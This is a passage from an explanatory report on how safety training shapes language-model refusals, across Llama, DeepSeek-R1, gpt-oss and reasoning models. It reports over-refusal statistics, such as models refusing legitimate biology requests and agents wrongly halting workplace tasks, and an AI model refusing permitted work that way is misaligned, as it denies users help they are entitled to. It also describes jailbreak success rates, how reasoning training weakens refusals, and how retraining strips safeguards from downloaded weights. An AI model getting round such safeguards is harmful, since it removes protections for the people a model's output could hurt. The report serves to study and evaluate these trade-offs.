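Another technique may have contributed to Llama 2's preachy tone. Meta added an instruction to be safe and responsible before a prompt, then trained the model to give the resulting answer without the instruction. One such instruction was to point out what was problematic about the question when in doubt. Using this technique on harmless prompts caused more false refusals, so Meta used it only on adversarial prompts, and only when the safety reward model scored the new answer higher than the original. Llama 2's reward rule, which ignored helpfulness on prompts with a safety tag, presumably had a similar effect.

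*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, and suggests that the wording of the training examples matters as much as their number. Some examples contained only a one-sentence refusal, some only an explanation of the problem, and some both. The table shows the share of XSTest's safe prompts that each version of the model answered after training.

| Safety examples | Refusal sentence only | Explanation only | Both |
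|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 71% | 39% |
| 512 | 32% | 75% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 71% | 36% |

With 2,048 refusal sentences, the share fell to 16%. Every version in the table complied with at most 6% of the harmful prompts in two tests, so the explanations made the model much more helpful with very little loss of safety. A likely reason is that a model can learn to give a stock refusal automatically, whereas an explanation has to mention what is wrong with the particular request.

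### What Meta changed for Llama 3

Users complained about Llama 2's refusals soon after its release in July 2023. One well-known complaint was that it wouldn't explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program.

In the model card for the first Llama 3 models, in April 2024, Meta wrote that it had heard such complaints from developers and had improved its fine-tuning so that Llama 3 would be much less likely than Llama 2 to refuse wrongly. Meta already knew about wrongful refusals, having published its own measurements of them alongside Llama 2, so the complaints probably persuaded the company to give the problem a higher priority.

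*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes Meta's two main safety measures, the violation rate and the false refusal rate. Meta built test sets of more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability, mixing adversarial prompts with borderline ones, such as a question about how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. The paper's account of the safety training doesn't mention complaints.

Meta also added borderline prompts with helpful answers to the supervised fine-tuning and preference data, using a higher proportion of them in the most difficult risk areas. Llama 2's safety comparisons had lacked such examples. Meta found that the quality of the safety data mattered more than the quantity. It also wrote a guideline for the tone of refusals.

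The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data in its training mix than the 70-billion-parameter model to reach similar safety, and it was worse at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones. People who run a model on their own computers often choose a small version, so they probably get a worse trade-off between safety and helpfulness than they would expect from the largest model's scores.

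Meta reported that its largest Llama 3 model had a much lower violation rate than a competing open model but a higher false refusal rate. These results are difficult to check because Meta did not name the competitor or publish the prompts. Meta also compared Llama 3 only with rivals, so the results don't show how far false refusals fell from Llama 2.

The figures for Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier that Meta released as a guardrail, are more informative. Developers can use it to check users' prompts, the model's answers, or both. The middle columns show the change in each rate on Meta's English tests. The last two columns apply those changes to the earlier example, which started with 500 harmful answers and 1,000 needless refusals.

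| What Llama Guard checks | Violation rate | False refusal rate | Harmful answers prevented | Needless refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | −76% | +95% | 380 | 950 |
| Answers | −75% | +25% | 375 | 250 |
| Both | −86% | +102% | 430 | 1,020 |

Checking answers prevents almost as much harm as checking prompts and causes about a quarter as many extra refusals. For example, a prompt about a bomb drink looks alarming, but the answer is just a cocktail recipe. Checking both prevents 55 more harmful answers than checking answers alone but causes 770 more refusals, so it would be worthwhile only for severe harms.

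Developers who download a model can also reduce needless refusals themselves. *FalseReject* (2025) introduced 16,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, including 15,000 with answers for training, and found that training on them reduces needless refusals while preserving general ability. The firm behind the plumber's invoicing app could do this without asking the lab. If it could reach the model only through a hosted service, it would need the provider to offer fine-tuning.

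### Where models stand on over-refusal tests

XSTest and OR-Bench are public tests for needless refusals. XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts that sound unsafe, many of which rely on double meanings or figures of speech, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast (*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, 2025). A model that answers everything would do perfectly on the safe prompts but fail on the unsafe ones. OR-Bench covers ten kinds of sensitive subject, including deception, self-harm and violence. Its hard set has 1,319 acceptable prompts, and a separate set has 600 toxic prompts as a control.

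XSTest no longer separates the best models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares six closed models on XSTest's safe prompts, OR-Bench's hard set, and FalseReject. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused, counting only cases where two judge models agreed.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench (hard) | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
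| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |

Users of Opus 5 would get fewer answers than this result suggests, because a classifier on Anthropic's service blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench prompts. The classifier accounted for almost three-quarters of the prompts that got no answer. Comparing a downloaded model with a hosted service therefore means comparing a model alone with a system that may include other safeguards.

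*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest comparison of needless refusals across open-weight models. It also measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are attacks designed to get around a model's safety training. Both columns are scores out of 100, and a higher OR-Bench score means fewer needless refusals.

| Model | OR-Bench | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0 | 47.8 |
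| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.2 | 51.8 |
| Phi-4 | 62.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.0 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 38.5 | 99.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 23.4 | 87.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.8 | 91.9 |

Earlier Llama models refused to give recipes for Christmas crack, a candy. Llama now refuses far fewer harmless requests, but Llama 3.3 is also the easiest of these models to jailbreak. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are at the other extreme. The larger one failed on about 85% of borderline prompts, even though it reasons about a written policy, which might be expected to help.

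The trade-off is much weaker than the table suggests. Across all the models that Deniz and colleagues tested, the correlation between jailbreak resistance and the overall score for avoiding needless refusals was −0.39, which would account for only about 15% of the variation. Labs can improve on both at once. From Claude 3.5 Haiku to the later Claude Haiku 4.5, the OR-Bench score rose from 20.3 to 80.7 and the jailbreak resistance score rose from 70.5 to 98.5.

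All of these scores are rough. Deniz and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5 mini on OR-Bench (80.7 to 65.9), but the comparison of closed models found that Haiku refused more. The two studies used different judges and settings. Deniz and colleagues also limited each response to 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off some models that reason at length, such as GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss. Simple word-matching is even less reliable, because some models open with a stock refusal and then answer anyway.

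A model can refuse far more legitimate requests in a specialist field than its general score implies. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on requests about biological research, and three of them refused more than half of the prompts written to be plainly legitimate. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the legitimate prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, so risk alone can't explain its refusals. A biologist would find such a model close to useless for some work, even if it scored well on XSTest.

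Agents make the same mistake when they stop before an action they should take. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a test of decisions in workplace tasks, models wrongly held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and wrongly went ahead in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. An agent that stops so often saves its user little time, though that balance may suit one about to delete a database.

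### Giving a safe partial answer

A model can help partially instead of fully complying or refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that its safety policy allows.

OpenAI wanted to fix a weakness in refusal training, which teaches a model to guess the user's intent from the wording of the request. Its earlier o3 model gave full technical details for setting off a firework material from a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise. It refused outright when the wording sounded more suspicious, even though the information requested was the same and just as dangerous.

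The new method keeps the first stage of deliberative alignment, in which the model learns to reason about the policy. But the model now learns three kinds of response. It can answer in full, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or decline with a reason and an alternative. In reinforcement learning, each response earns the reward

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. A serious violation has a safety score of 0, so it earns nothing however useful it is, while a minor one loses only part of its reward. The helpfulness score includes indirect help, such as a useful alternative.

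With the invented scores for the three replies to the request for a fake bank email, the convincing fake earns 0.90 × 0.05, or about 0.05. The one-line refusal earns 0.10 × 0.99, or about 0.10, and the safe alternative earns 0.60 × 0.95, or 0.57. The safe alternative gets the highest reward without anyone having to tag the prompt, whereas under Llama 2's rule the bare refusal got it whenever the prompt was tagged.

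OpenAI tested safe completions by training two otherwise identical models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, the safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives the lowest mark to a bare refusal and a higher one to a response that offers an alternative, as the model was trained to do.

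Human reviewers are a better check because they used their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy. They compared the two models on prompts about illicit behaviour and rated 90% of the second model's answers safe, and 87% of the first's. They found the second model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the first in 30%.

GPT-5's remaining failures were also milder than o3's. Among unsafe answers about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, although the two models differ in many other ways. In the controlled experiment, safety fell only on openly malicious requests about illicit acts, and only slightly. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

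These experiments involved closed models, which OpenAI can monitor after release. A partial answer is riskier from a model that people can download. Someone could ask for general guidance on ten parts of a dangerous procedure, use each answer to sharpen the next question, and assemble the results. A lab that hosts the model may notice this pattern and block the account, but it can't do either when the model runs on a private machine.

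A lab that publishes weights therefore has reason to be stricter about the most severe harms and accept more refusals. Safe completions lose much less of their value for fraud or insults, where a leaked detail adds little to what is already available. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more conservative method, which keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and a constructive alternative. However, this method steers the model while it runs, so it would protect people using a downloaded copy only if their software included it.

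### Refusals that a government requires

The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, is unusually direct about how much refusals lowered a model's score. On Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions in Chinese, R1 scored 63.7%, while the older DeepSeek-V3 scored 68.0%. DeepSeek attributed the drop mainly to R1 refusing certain questions after its safety training, and reported that without that training R1 could have scored over 70%, more than six percentage points higher. R1 could presumably still have answered the questions it refused, so this differs from a loss of reasoning or coding ability.

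DeepSeek did not say which questions R1 refused. Some may have sounded dangerous, like the prompts that Llama 2 refused by mistake. Others may have been about subjects that Chinese rules restrict, and those refusals would have a different purpose.

A safety refusal, such as declining to write a fraudster's email, is meant to keep people from getting hurt. A political refusal withholds information or an opinion because a government forbids the service from providing it, even if the answer is true and harmless. China's standard counts both as safety. If a model refuses to answer a factual question about the 1989 killings in Beijing, a Chinese test could count the refusal as correct, while a user in another country would call it needless. A single refusal rate can't reflect both judgments, so evaluators need to count political refusals separately.

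One way to identify political refusals trained to meet a country's rules is to ask matching questions about different governments. A model that is cautious about politics in general should decline to criticise any government, while a model trained to meet one country's rules may refuse only when the question concerns that country. If a company publishes the weights from its public service, the refusals trained into them can also affect people the rules don't cover.

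Partial answers make these restrictions harder to detect. A model might answer a forbidden question by stating only the official position. A test that counts only refusals would record that as a helpful answer, so evaluators also have to check what the answer omits.

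## Does safety training reduce capability, and does capability training reduce safety?

R1 lost points on Chinese SimpleQA mainly because it refused questions. A more serious problem would be safety training that made a model worse at solving problems it still attempts. Training on maths problems can also make a model less safe, for example by making it more willing to write an email for a fraudster. Researchers have found both effects, mostly in models far smaller than those DeepSeek and Moonshot release.

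### What safety training costs in reasoning

The usual names for the first effect are the alignment tax and the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to work by Askell and others in 2021. For reasoning, *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it through the change

$$\Delta_r=\mathcal{J}_r(\theta)-\mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0)$$

where $\mathcal{J}_r$ is the model's performance on reasoning tasks, $\theta_0$ is its parameters before safety training and $\theta$ is its parameters afterwards. If the change is negative, the size of the drop is the tax. Measuring it takes two copies of a model that differ only in safety training.

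*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that other researchers had built by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen assistants on worked solutions. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1 for five passes on 1,000 harmful prompts with safe answers. They tried two sets of answers. In DirectRefusal, every answer is a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, each answer contains long reasoning before the response. The table gives scores on competition maths (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA), and the share of 1,000 new harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer.

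| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen assistant | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1, after reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| s1.1 + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |
| s1.1 + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's reasoning score by 31 points, to below its level before reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered the reasoning score by 7 points. Its ten-point drop on AIME 2024 amounts to only three problems, because the test has 30, but scores on the two larger tests fell too.

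DirectRefusal probably reduced capability so much because every example showed the model thinking briefly and then stopping, and none contained a maths problem. A lab would normally mix safety examples with many others, as Reflection did for Beam, so Huang and colleagues' figures probably overstate how much capability a careful lab would lose.

A model can also lose reasoning ability without becoming safer. When Huang and colleagues trained another 32-billion-parameter model, LIMO, on SafeChain, its GPQA score fell from 49.5 to 41.4 and its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. After the same training, a model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers lost only one point on GPQA, and its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect that this model lost less because SafeChain's answers, which a related DeepSeek model had written, already resembled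 its own.

*ThinkSafe* (2026) builds on the same idea by having each model write its own safety examples. On Qwen3-8B, the average of the harmful-answer and needless-refusal rates fell from 19.6% to 4.5%, while reasoning scores stayed close to the original model's or rose above them. But on an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 (trained on R1's answers), developers still had to choose between safety and reasoning, because a rival method, STAR-1, had a better safety average (13.6% against ThinkSafe's 19.1%) but a worse reasoning score (64.5% against 67.6%).

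Papers on other methods also report small losses. *AdvChain* (2025) teaches a model to correct its reasoning when it becomes needlessly hesitant. AIME scores fell by about two points on models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and the other maths and coding scores changed by about a point or less. *Beyond SFT* (2025) replaces supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which gave the best safety and the best reasoning of the methods it compared on Qwen3-8B. During safety training, RPSA freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning.

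Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which maths scores don't measure. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), STAR-1 and another safety method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's rate of needless refusals on XSTest from 1.6% to 36.4% and 41.2%.

### R1's scores before and after its last stage

R1 has 671 billion parameters, so it could provide evidence at a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores from just before and just after the last stage of training, the one that rewarded safety.

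| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1746 | 2029 |
| ArenaHard (answers to difficult user prompts) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 66.9 | 63.7 |

These results can't isolate the effect of safety training, though they seem to show almost no loss of capability. The stage included reasoning problems throughout, and DeepSeek added the helpfulness and safety prompts together near the end. If the safety prompts had lowered the AIME score by two points and everything else had raised it by nearly four, the table would look the same. The jump on ArenaHard most likely came from the helpfulness reward, especially since DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's prompt format to collect the judgements behind that reward.

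To measure how much safety training reduced capability, DeepSeek would have had to repeat that last part of training without the safety prompts. It did run this kind of test on its reward for keeping to one language. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with that reward did about as well at maths as one trained without it, and slightly worse at coding. For safety, DeepSeek published only its estimate for Chinese SimpleQA, where it attributed the lower score to refusals.

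### Was R1 less safe than DeepSeek-V3?

DeepSeek-V3 is the ordinary chat model that DeepSeek released a month before R1. DeepSeek tested both models on 1,120 of its own questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and then again with the questions wrapped in jailbreak instructions from a collection of 2,232. The table shows the share of answers that were unsafe when the models ran without the guardrail DeepSeek uses on its hosted service.

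| Questions | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 20.3% | 19.7% |
| Illegal activity | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| Harm to people | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 16.9% |
| All of these | 17.6% | 25.2% |
| All, with jailbreaks | 36.4% | 85.9% |

R1 was much easier to jailbreak than V3. With the guardrail, the share of unsafe responses to jailbreaks was only 2.3% for V3 and 4.3% for R1, but the download doesn't include it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study, also found some evidence that R1 was "substantially less safe" than V3.

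On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, V3 scored 67 for safety and R1 scored 35. But R1 scored 58 when DeepSeek judged only its final answers, so most of the gap came from harmful text in its reasoning. DeepSeek also found that R1 did badly on copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, which are less worrying than questions about weapons. On a 50-language version of DeepSeek's own questions, the two models' safety scores were nearly equal, at 75.3% and 74.2%.

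This comparison doesn't show that reasoning training removed R1's safety training. DeepSeek trained R1 from the same pretrained model as V3, not from the finished V3. R1 learned from some of V3's fine-tuning data, but it got safety rewards only near the end of its training, so it may have learned less about safety to begin with.

The gap also varies among reasoning models. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested later DeepSeek models on six kinds of harmful request. Updated versions of V3 and R1 had average results within a point of each other, and turning on reasoning in V3.1 changed its average by less than two points.

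### How reasoning training weakens refusals

The first two rows of Huang and colleagues' results are a better test because s1.1 and LIMO started from the same finished assistant. Training on worked solutions raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4% for s1.1 and to 29.5% for LIMO. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports similar damage to safety in the OpenThinker models, which were trained without safety data, and suggests adding some in future.

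The method of capability training also seems to affect safety. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions with reinforcement learning on problems that have checkable answers. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers by 25 percentage points on average, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 3.

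Their explanation starts with the best policy that reinforcement learning could reach:

$$p^\star(r\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)\,e^{g_x(r)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $r$ is a way of responding to prompt $x$, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability before training, and $g_x(r)$ is its chance of earning the reward. $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

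Suppose a model is equally likely to refuse the fraudster or comply. A reward for correct maths gives no reward to either response, so the probabilities stay at 50%. If complying received the full reward and $\beta$ were 0.5, complying would become $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as refusing, and the refusal rate would fall to 12%. More generally, Cho and colleagues prove that average safety doesn't change if a response's chance of earning the reward is independent of whether it is safe.

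The weakness of this argument is that the formula treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Training on maths can therefore change how the model answers the fraudster, even though no reward depended on that answer.

Cho and colleagues' detailed results suggest that this may happen. Their average combines assistants that had already had safety training with raw models that hadn't, and some of the raw models became safer. But the 32-billion-parameter assistant became less safe after reinforcement learning, with its rate of harmful answers on the largest set of harmful prompts rising from 9.9% to 15.7%. Fine-tuning the same assistant instead raised the rate more, to 27.5% in one model and 50.3% in another. However, reinforcement learning improved reasoning only modestly, so it may have reduced safety less partly because it changed the models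 less.

### Are the refusals gone or only suppressed?

If reasoning training erases what a model learned about handling harmful requests, the lab has to teach it again. If the training only suppresses that behaviour, a small repair might restore it.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) gives one reason to think the knowledge survives. After training on harmless reasoning problems, models helped with harmful requests even though they could still recognise the harm. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would refuse. The predicted chance of refusal dropped sharply at the very end of the reasoning. However, *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that reasoning training made especially large changes to neurons that matter for safety, so the training may do some lasting damage.

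Li, Si and colleagues tried to restore the refusals in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026). Adding safety examples to the prompt cut one 8-billion-parameter model's harmful answers from 33% to 17%, but its score on school-level maths problems fell from 88% to 77%. The researchers then removed neurons that were important for reasoning but not for safety, and the model became much safer. Removing neurons at random had no such effect.

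That could mean that reasoning had been suppressing the refusals, or that the damaged model was no longer capable enough to give a harmful answer. The random removals don't fully rule out the second explanation, because they may have left the most important neurons intact.

Li and colleagues' repair method, SafeReAct, is more useful in practice because it keeps the reasoning neurons. It trains small add-on sets of weights, called adapters, so that the model's internal activity on harmful prompts resembles that of the damaged but safer copy. The training also keeps the model's activity on reasoning problems close to the original. SafeReAct improved the safety of four reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters without reducing their reasoning performance, and it also worked on a medical model.

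It is less clear whether SafeReAct recovers a model's original safety training. Three of the four reasoning models were distilled from R1, and according to DeepSeek's list of starting models, at least two of them began as models that hadn't been fully trained as assistants. Those starting models may have had little safety training to suppress, and the distilled models' refusals could have come from R1's answers instead.

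Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models distilled from R1 became much safer when reasoning was switched off. They then trained models to decide whether to refuse before starting to reason, guided by the decisions of a safe model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way failed to refuse 5.4% of one set of forbidden requests, down from 66.0%, and its reasoning scores stayed about the same.

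But an early decision gives the model less chance to identify the security officer's request for a fake bank email as legitimate. Chen and colleagues also count anything other than a refusal as a failure, so their safety score gives no credit for a safe partial answer.

OpenAI took the opposite approach with gpt-oss, which reasons about the safety policy before it answers. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a paper from Huawei, compared 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters. The three safest were all reasoning models, including the two gpt-oss models. Reasoning ability doesn't have to make a model unsafe, although the gpt-oss models also refuse many borderline requests.

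Whether reasoning makes a model safer or riskier can depend on the model's size. *SafeRBench* (2025) tested Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on and off. Reasoning made the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, riskier and mid-sized models safer, but it made the largest, with 235 billion, riskier. The repairs by Li and Chen's teams might therefore work differently on a model the size of R1, and especially on one with trillions of parameters.

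### Why safety lasted in tool-using agents

Plaut (2026) found in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* that most of the gains from safety training survived later training for helpfulness, which Plaut had expected to erode them. The experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which an agent works with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate, and the danger comes from the agent's actions. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes medicine without saying how much. One model guessed a dose and changed the prescription before safety training, but asked the user to confirm the amount afterwards.

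Plaut trained four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using direct preference optimisation and adapters. Some learned safety first and then helpfulness, and others learned in the opposite order. Plaut measured how much of the safety training lasted with

$$\text{Persist}(S)=\frac{\text{Safety}(S,H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)}$$

where $S$ is safety training, $H$ is helpfulness training, and $S,H$ is safety followed by helpfulness. If the safety scores were 1.4 after helpfulness training alone, 2.4 after safety training alone and 2.24 after both, the result would be 0.84. That was also the real average, so 84% of the safety gain lasted. In the opposite order, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived later safety training.

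These results differ from those for reasoning models partly because "safety" means something different here. Refusing the fraudster conflicts directly with giving a full answer, but an agent that asks about a missing dose can still be helpful. On ToolEmu, an agent that spots missing information and offers clear options typically gets full marks for safety and two out of three for helpfulness. Helpfulness training is therefore less likely to remove the cautious behaviour.

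Another difference is that Plaut's helpfulness stage used the same tasks as the safety stage and penalised the model for moving away from its safety-trained version, whereas fine-tuning on worked solutions moves a model to a new kind of task and normally has no such penalty. But the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the safety stage also had one and changed the models much more. Plaut also hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

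Across all the ways Plaut trained the models, larger safety gains still came with larger helpfulness losses, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation. Training for safety and helpfulness at once produced a result on the same line, so it didn't avoid the trade-off. This doesn't seem to be a fundamental limit, because GPT-5.1 scored 2.51 out of 3 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness on the same tasks, while Phi-4 scored 1.74 and 2.69. Plaut had relatively few suitable examples for training on both goals together, which may be why the smaller models didn't learn to score well on both.

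### What the order of training means for a lab

A lab that does safety training last can be more confident that the finished model refuses harmful requests, but it may damage abilities the model learned earlier. Doing capability training last can undo refusals, particularly if the data consists of worked solutions with no safety examples. A lab can also mix the two in the final stage, as DeepSeek did with R1. Whatever the order, the lab has to repeat its safety tests after the last stage, because results from an earlier version may no longer hold.

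Teaching safety much earlier might make the order matter less. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes teaching it between pretraining and post-training, when the model is still learning to predict text but from a smaller, more carefully chosen collection.

For each prompt, harmful or harmless, the model being trained writes a short document covering the goal, the relevant knowledge, the constraints, the possible consequences, the best way to respond and how to check the facts. It then writes its reasoning and an answer, and a judge model rejects poor examples. A maths problem and an attempt to steal a password follow the same outline, so the model practises thinking about consequences as part of ordinary problem-solving. The method used about 185,000 prompts and 200 million tokens.

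Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, either on equal numbers of safety and general examples or on general examples alone. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. Two of the rows are results with safety data that other researchers designed for earlier stages of training.

| Safety training before fine-tuning | Harmful requests answered (mixed fine-tuning) | Harmful requests answered (general only) | General ability (general only) |
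|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 13.6% | 59.4 |
| Safety Pretraining data | 7.7% | 17.3% | 74.6 |
| Alignment Pretraining data | 7.3% | 14.5% | 73.3 |
| Safety mid-training | 5.5% | 7.6% | 74.9 |

The mid-trained model lost some safety when fine-tuning included no safety examples, but much less than the models trained on the two older datasets. In reinforcement learning, removing the safety prompts and rewards lowered the final safety score by 13.2 points for the ordinary 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.4 points for the mid-trained one.

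The timing of training seems to matter as well as the data. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the model still answered 22.8% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning on the reasoning examples, but 7.5% after mid-training on the same examples. Mid-training also teaches the model to predict the prompts and probably uses different settings, so it is hard to tell which difference was responsible.

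The gains in general ability are weaker evidence that safety training does not reduce capability, because mid-training includes many ordinary problems as well as harmful requests, and the model without mid-training missed that practice. When Zhao and colleagues used only harmful prompts, the model stopped answering harmful requests altogether, but needless refusals rose sharply and general ability fell. The mix with the best balance had 25% harmful prompts.

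Mid-training may also matter less for larger models. Without it, the 8-billion-parameter model, the largest that Zhao and colleagues tested, answered 12.6% of harmful requests after mixed fine-tuning and 11.6% after general fine-tuning, so there was no loss of safety for mid-training to prevent.

If the method works at the scale of DeepSeek's models, it would be especially useful for open weights. The firm behind the plumber's invoicing app could fine-tune a downloaded model on its own invoices with less risk of accidentally weakening the model's refusals. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the method against someone who retrains a model to remove its refusals.

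## Which protections survive once anyone can download the weights?

Safety training changes the weights, so its effects reach everyone who downloads the model. A lab's hosted service also has protections that are separate from the model and stay on the lab's machines.

| Protection | Does it come with the download? | Can the person running the model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered pretraining data | Yes, as missing knowledge | Not directly, but they can supply or teach what is missing |
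| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes |
| Guardrails | No, though some labs release them separately | Yes, by leaving them out |
| Monitoring by the lab | No | There is nothing to remove |
| Account bans | No | There is nothing to remove |
| Later patches | No, each one is a new download | Yes, by keeping the old version |

Whether a protection survives depends largely on who runs the model. The firm behind the plumber's invoicing app downloaded its model in good faith and may want safeguards against misuse by its customers. A fraudster who downloads the same weights controls how they run and can leave out any guardrail that the operator has to install.

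### From filtered data to later patches

Filtering the pretraining data leaves a gap in the model's knowledge that no one can fill by changing a setting. Someone can still train the model on the missing material or paste it into a prompt.

Trained refusals can work well in the model as released. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers to 97.9% to 99.3% of prompts containing known jailbreaks, depending on the subject, about as well as the closed o4-mini. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that a modest amount of retraining can undo trained refusals, and that people have already published thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled.

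A firm that builds on a downloaded model can also write its own rules into the system prompt, but they work only to the extent that the model puts them ahead of users' requests. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user tried to make the model write a phrase that the system prompt prohibited. The larger gpt-oss model resisted 78.0% of the time, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini, a closed model. The invoicing firm would therefore get less protection from its system prompt than OpenAI gets from one on o4-mini.

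The firm also has to supply its own guardrails. OpenAI warns that some companies will need to add safeguards to match those on OpenAI's own service.

The lab also can't monitor downloaded copies or ban their users, since it can't see what happens on other people's machines. Companies that host open models for paying customers can monitor and ban those customers, but a banned fraudster can switch to another host or run the model privately.

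Patches have a similar limit, because anyone who prefers a model's old behaviour can keep the old file. A careful firm will probably install the improved version. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, but it cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper.

### DeepSeek-R1 with and without its guardrail

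DeepSeek's hosted service has a guardrail, which the company calls a risk control system, that doesn't come with the downloaded weights. The safety report in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* gives results for the model with and without this guardrail, so the difference measures how much protection is lost when someone runs the model alone.

After each exchange, the guardrail compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the message and R1's answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with the eleven safety standards DeepSeek wrote for the service. V3 identifies which standards, if any, the answer breaks, and the system uses that result to determine whether to withdraw the answer.

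DeepSeek tested both versions, with and without jailbreaks, on the 1,120 questions it had used to compare R1 with V3. GPT-4o sorted the responses into unsafe answers, refusals and safe answers, and agreed with human reviewers on more than 95% of a sample. DeepSeek published the percentages of unsafe answers and refusals, and the rest were safe answers.

| | R1 alone | R1 with the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
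| Direct questions: unsafe answers | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| Direct questions: refusals | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| Direct questions: safe answers | 69.2% | 64.2% |
| With jailbreaks: unsafe answers | 85.9% | 4.3% |
| With jailbreaks: refusals | 1.9% | 87.3% |
| With jailbreaks: safe answers | 12.2% | 8.4% |

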